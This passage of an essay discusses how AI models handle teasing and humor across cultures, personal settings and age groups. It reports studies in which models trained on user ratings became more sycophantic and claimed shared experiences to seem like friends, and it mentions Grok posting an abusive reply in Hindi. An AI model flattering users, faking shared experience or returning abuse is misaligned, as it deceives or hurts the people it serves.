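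Most of the improvement came from learning from a varied crowd. More surprisingly, using individual profiles to tailor the model to each person raised ratings by only another 1.5 points. This favors a general skill, learned from many kinds of people, over a separate manner for each person. But the typical PRISM participant held only six conversations, which gives a model little to learn from, and people may differ more over teasing than over the subjects they discussed, such as values and controversies.

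Training a separate version for each country takes much more data. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for building country-specific add-ons to a model, has about 18,000 entries each for India and Brazil. *PLURAL* criticizes PRISM as too small for this purpose and heavily weighted toward Western countries. More data would make the add-on for India more accurate on average, but that one add-on would still have to serve more than a billion people with different senses of humor.

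### Letting people choose

People prefer telling an assistant what they want to having it guess. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate ways of personalizing an assistant, methods based on what users say or how they rate replies scored 74 out of 100 for acceptability, while methods that infer preferences from demographics, past chats or psychological traits scored 53. Participants' preferences were also fairly stable. When shown what they had written about AI behavior two years earlier, 92% said it still reflected their preferences, although almost half made some edits.

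That stability supports lasting settings for general style. But a user who usually likes sarcasm may not want it on the day of a funeral, so a setting should make teasing more likely without requiring it.

Many products offer ready-made personalities. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users four optional ones, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Menus like this are quick to use, and users can see and change what they picked. But each personality combines several choices. A programmer who wants sarcasm about bad code may not want it about their weight, and they can't separate the two by choosing "Cynic". The labels are also English character types, with the same translation problem as the word "tease". Plainly asking users how much teasing they want and which subjects are off limits would work better across languages.

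Businesses choose an assistant's tone for people who may not share their taste, and they can have trouble checking the result. *Whose Alignment?* found that, in one area of work, models with similar accuracy differed widely in how closely they followed an organization's decision process. Something similar could happen with tone. A game studio could read a sample of its pirate character's jokes and find them all funny, without noticing that the pirate teases players with English names and is polite to everyone else.

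User choice also needs limits. In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers. Some restrictions, such as those in law, would apply to everyone. The company providing the model could add its own, and users could tailor the rest. They worried that an assistant fitted closely to each person could encourage dependence and divide people further. The tiers suit humor well. No setting should allow contempt for an ethnic group, a bank may rule out jokes altogether, and users can decide within those limits whether to hear any.

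### A context rule needs worked examples

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) makes a good case against relying on judgment alone. An assistant sees only the current interaction and "rarely knows the user's full situation", so specific guidance makes its behavior more predictable. Greater intelligence doesn't settle which values to favor. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the public would have nothing definite to argue about. OpenAI compared its specification to a constitution combined with case law, which shows how general principles apply.

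When the company retired most of its style guidance seven months later, it gave up much of its case law on tone.

A context rule for teasing could state that users give the assistant limited permission to tease them when they tease it or ask to be teased. The developer could publish the rule with cases from several countries, written by people who live there, including some where the writers disagreed about the answer. One good case would be the message "Got 19% lol" in Korean, Turkish and Nigerian English.

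This rule works best in combination with others. By default, the assistant is cautious in its first reply to an ordinary message, and it can then loosen its tone in response to the conversation. A user's explicit choice takes priority over the assistant's guesses. Knowledge of a country helps the assistant understand what the user has written. The assistant will still be too stiff for people who enjoy teasing but never start it, unless they find the settings.

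Developers would have to test the specification with real people. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. Even after reading the person's conversations, it picked their favorite of the four models only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings pointed to the same favorite 69% of the time. Newer models may be better at this, but it is doubtful that a model playing a Brazilian can reliably judge whether a joke works in Brazil.

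### When matching the user goes wrong

Following a user's lead can turn into flattery. On a ten-point scale, the two models that Kirk and colleagues trained on people's ratings scored half a point higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.6 higher for acting like a friend. Users rated models higher for both traits. For replies of the same length, each extra point of sycophancy raised a model's rating by about 2.3 points out of 100. Acting like a friend included claiming shared experiences, as an assistant would do to pass itself off as an insider in a joke.

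In banter, an assistant can flatter by treating everything the user says as hilarious, or by joining in against whoever the user is annoyed with. But it can match a user's tone without taking their side. If a user writes, "My landlord is a clown, back me up here," the assistant can answer playfully and still point out that the lease allows the rent increase.

Matching the user's tone can also lead to escalation. In many insult games, the best reply tops the last one, so an assistant that plays to win will be harsher after ten turns than the user wanted. If the assistant stays milder than the user throughout, it won't drive the escalation, though the user still can. If the insults stop sounding playful, the assistant should stop returning them. Grok's abusive Hindi reply shows how bad matching can look when other people are reading.

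Self-deprecating jokes are a harder case. If the student writes, "19%, I'm such an idiot lol," matching the tone could mean agreeing that they are an idiot. The assistant can keep the tone just as light but joke about something else, such as the exam: "Whoever wrote question six has a lot to answer for." It should only mention question six if the student has already brought it up.

A cautious default avoids all of these problems because the assistant never matches a user's tone. A personality setting is the most prone to them, because it keeps pushing the assistant toward sarcasm however the conversation is going. Country rules don't help, because the problems develop between one user and the assistant.

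### Children, shared screens and second languages

Teenagers tease each other constantly, so many will greet the assistant with a friendly insult. But a tease that goes wrong may hurt a 13-year-old more than an adult. If an unwelcome tease lost 30 points instead of 9, the chance of welcome would have to exceed 97%, and the 94% from country B would no longer be enough. A child can also pick a sarcastic personality or borrow a parent's account, so a setting is weak evidence of who is typing. OpenAI's separate principles for users under 18 add safeguards. For humor, a sensible version would let the assistant joke with a child about homework or a football result, but not about looks or family, and would have it decline to roast a classmate.

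When a screen is shared, people who didn't agree to the teasing may also read it. A teacher who likes being insulted over lesson plans might open the same account in front of a class. The assistant can respond to clues such as "we" or "my students", but often there are none. A cautious default is safest in these cases, and saved settings and memories pose the greatest risk.

No specification can ensure the right tone everywhere, because it describes only the model. As OpenAI notes, memory and custom instructions are features of the product around the model. A button that lets users switch to a plain tone before anyone else looks at the screen would help more than adding another paragraph of rules to the specification.

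People writing in a second language are easy to misread. Someone who writes "Give me answer" may lack the English to ask more politely, rather than being rude or inviting rudeness back, and a learner may add "lol" to soften a sentence without joking. Misreadings like these could lead an assistant to mistake 5% of ordinary messages for teases. Rules that set tone by language would add other errors, since a Turkish engineer writing in English might get British banter.

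Users who struggle with English are also the least studied. PRISM's participants spoke English, and OpenAI's had to read it, though they could explain their choices in their own language, so both studies probably included few of them. With such a user, the assistant should avoid slang and irony, and make any joke too exaggerated to take literally. If the user responds to a joke as if it were serious, the assistant should say plainly that it was joking and return to the question.
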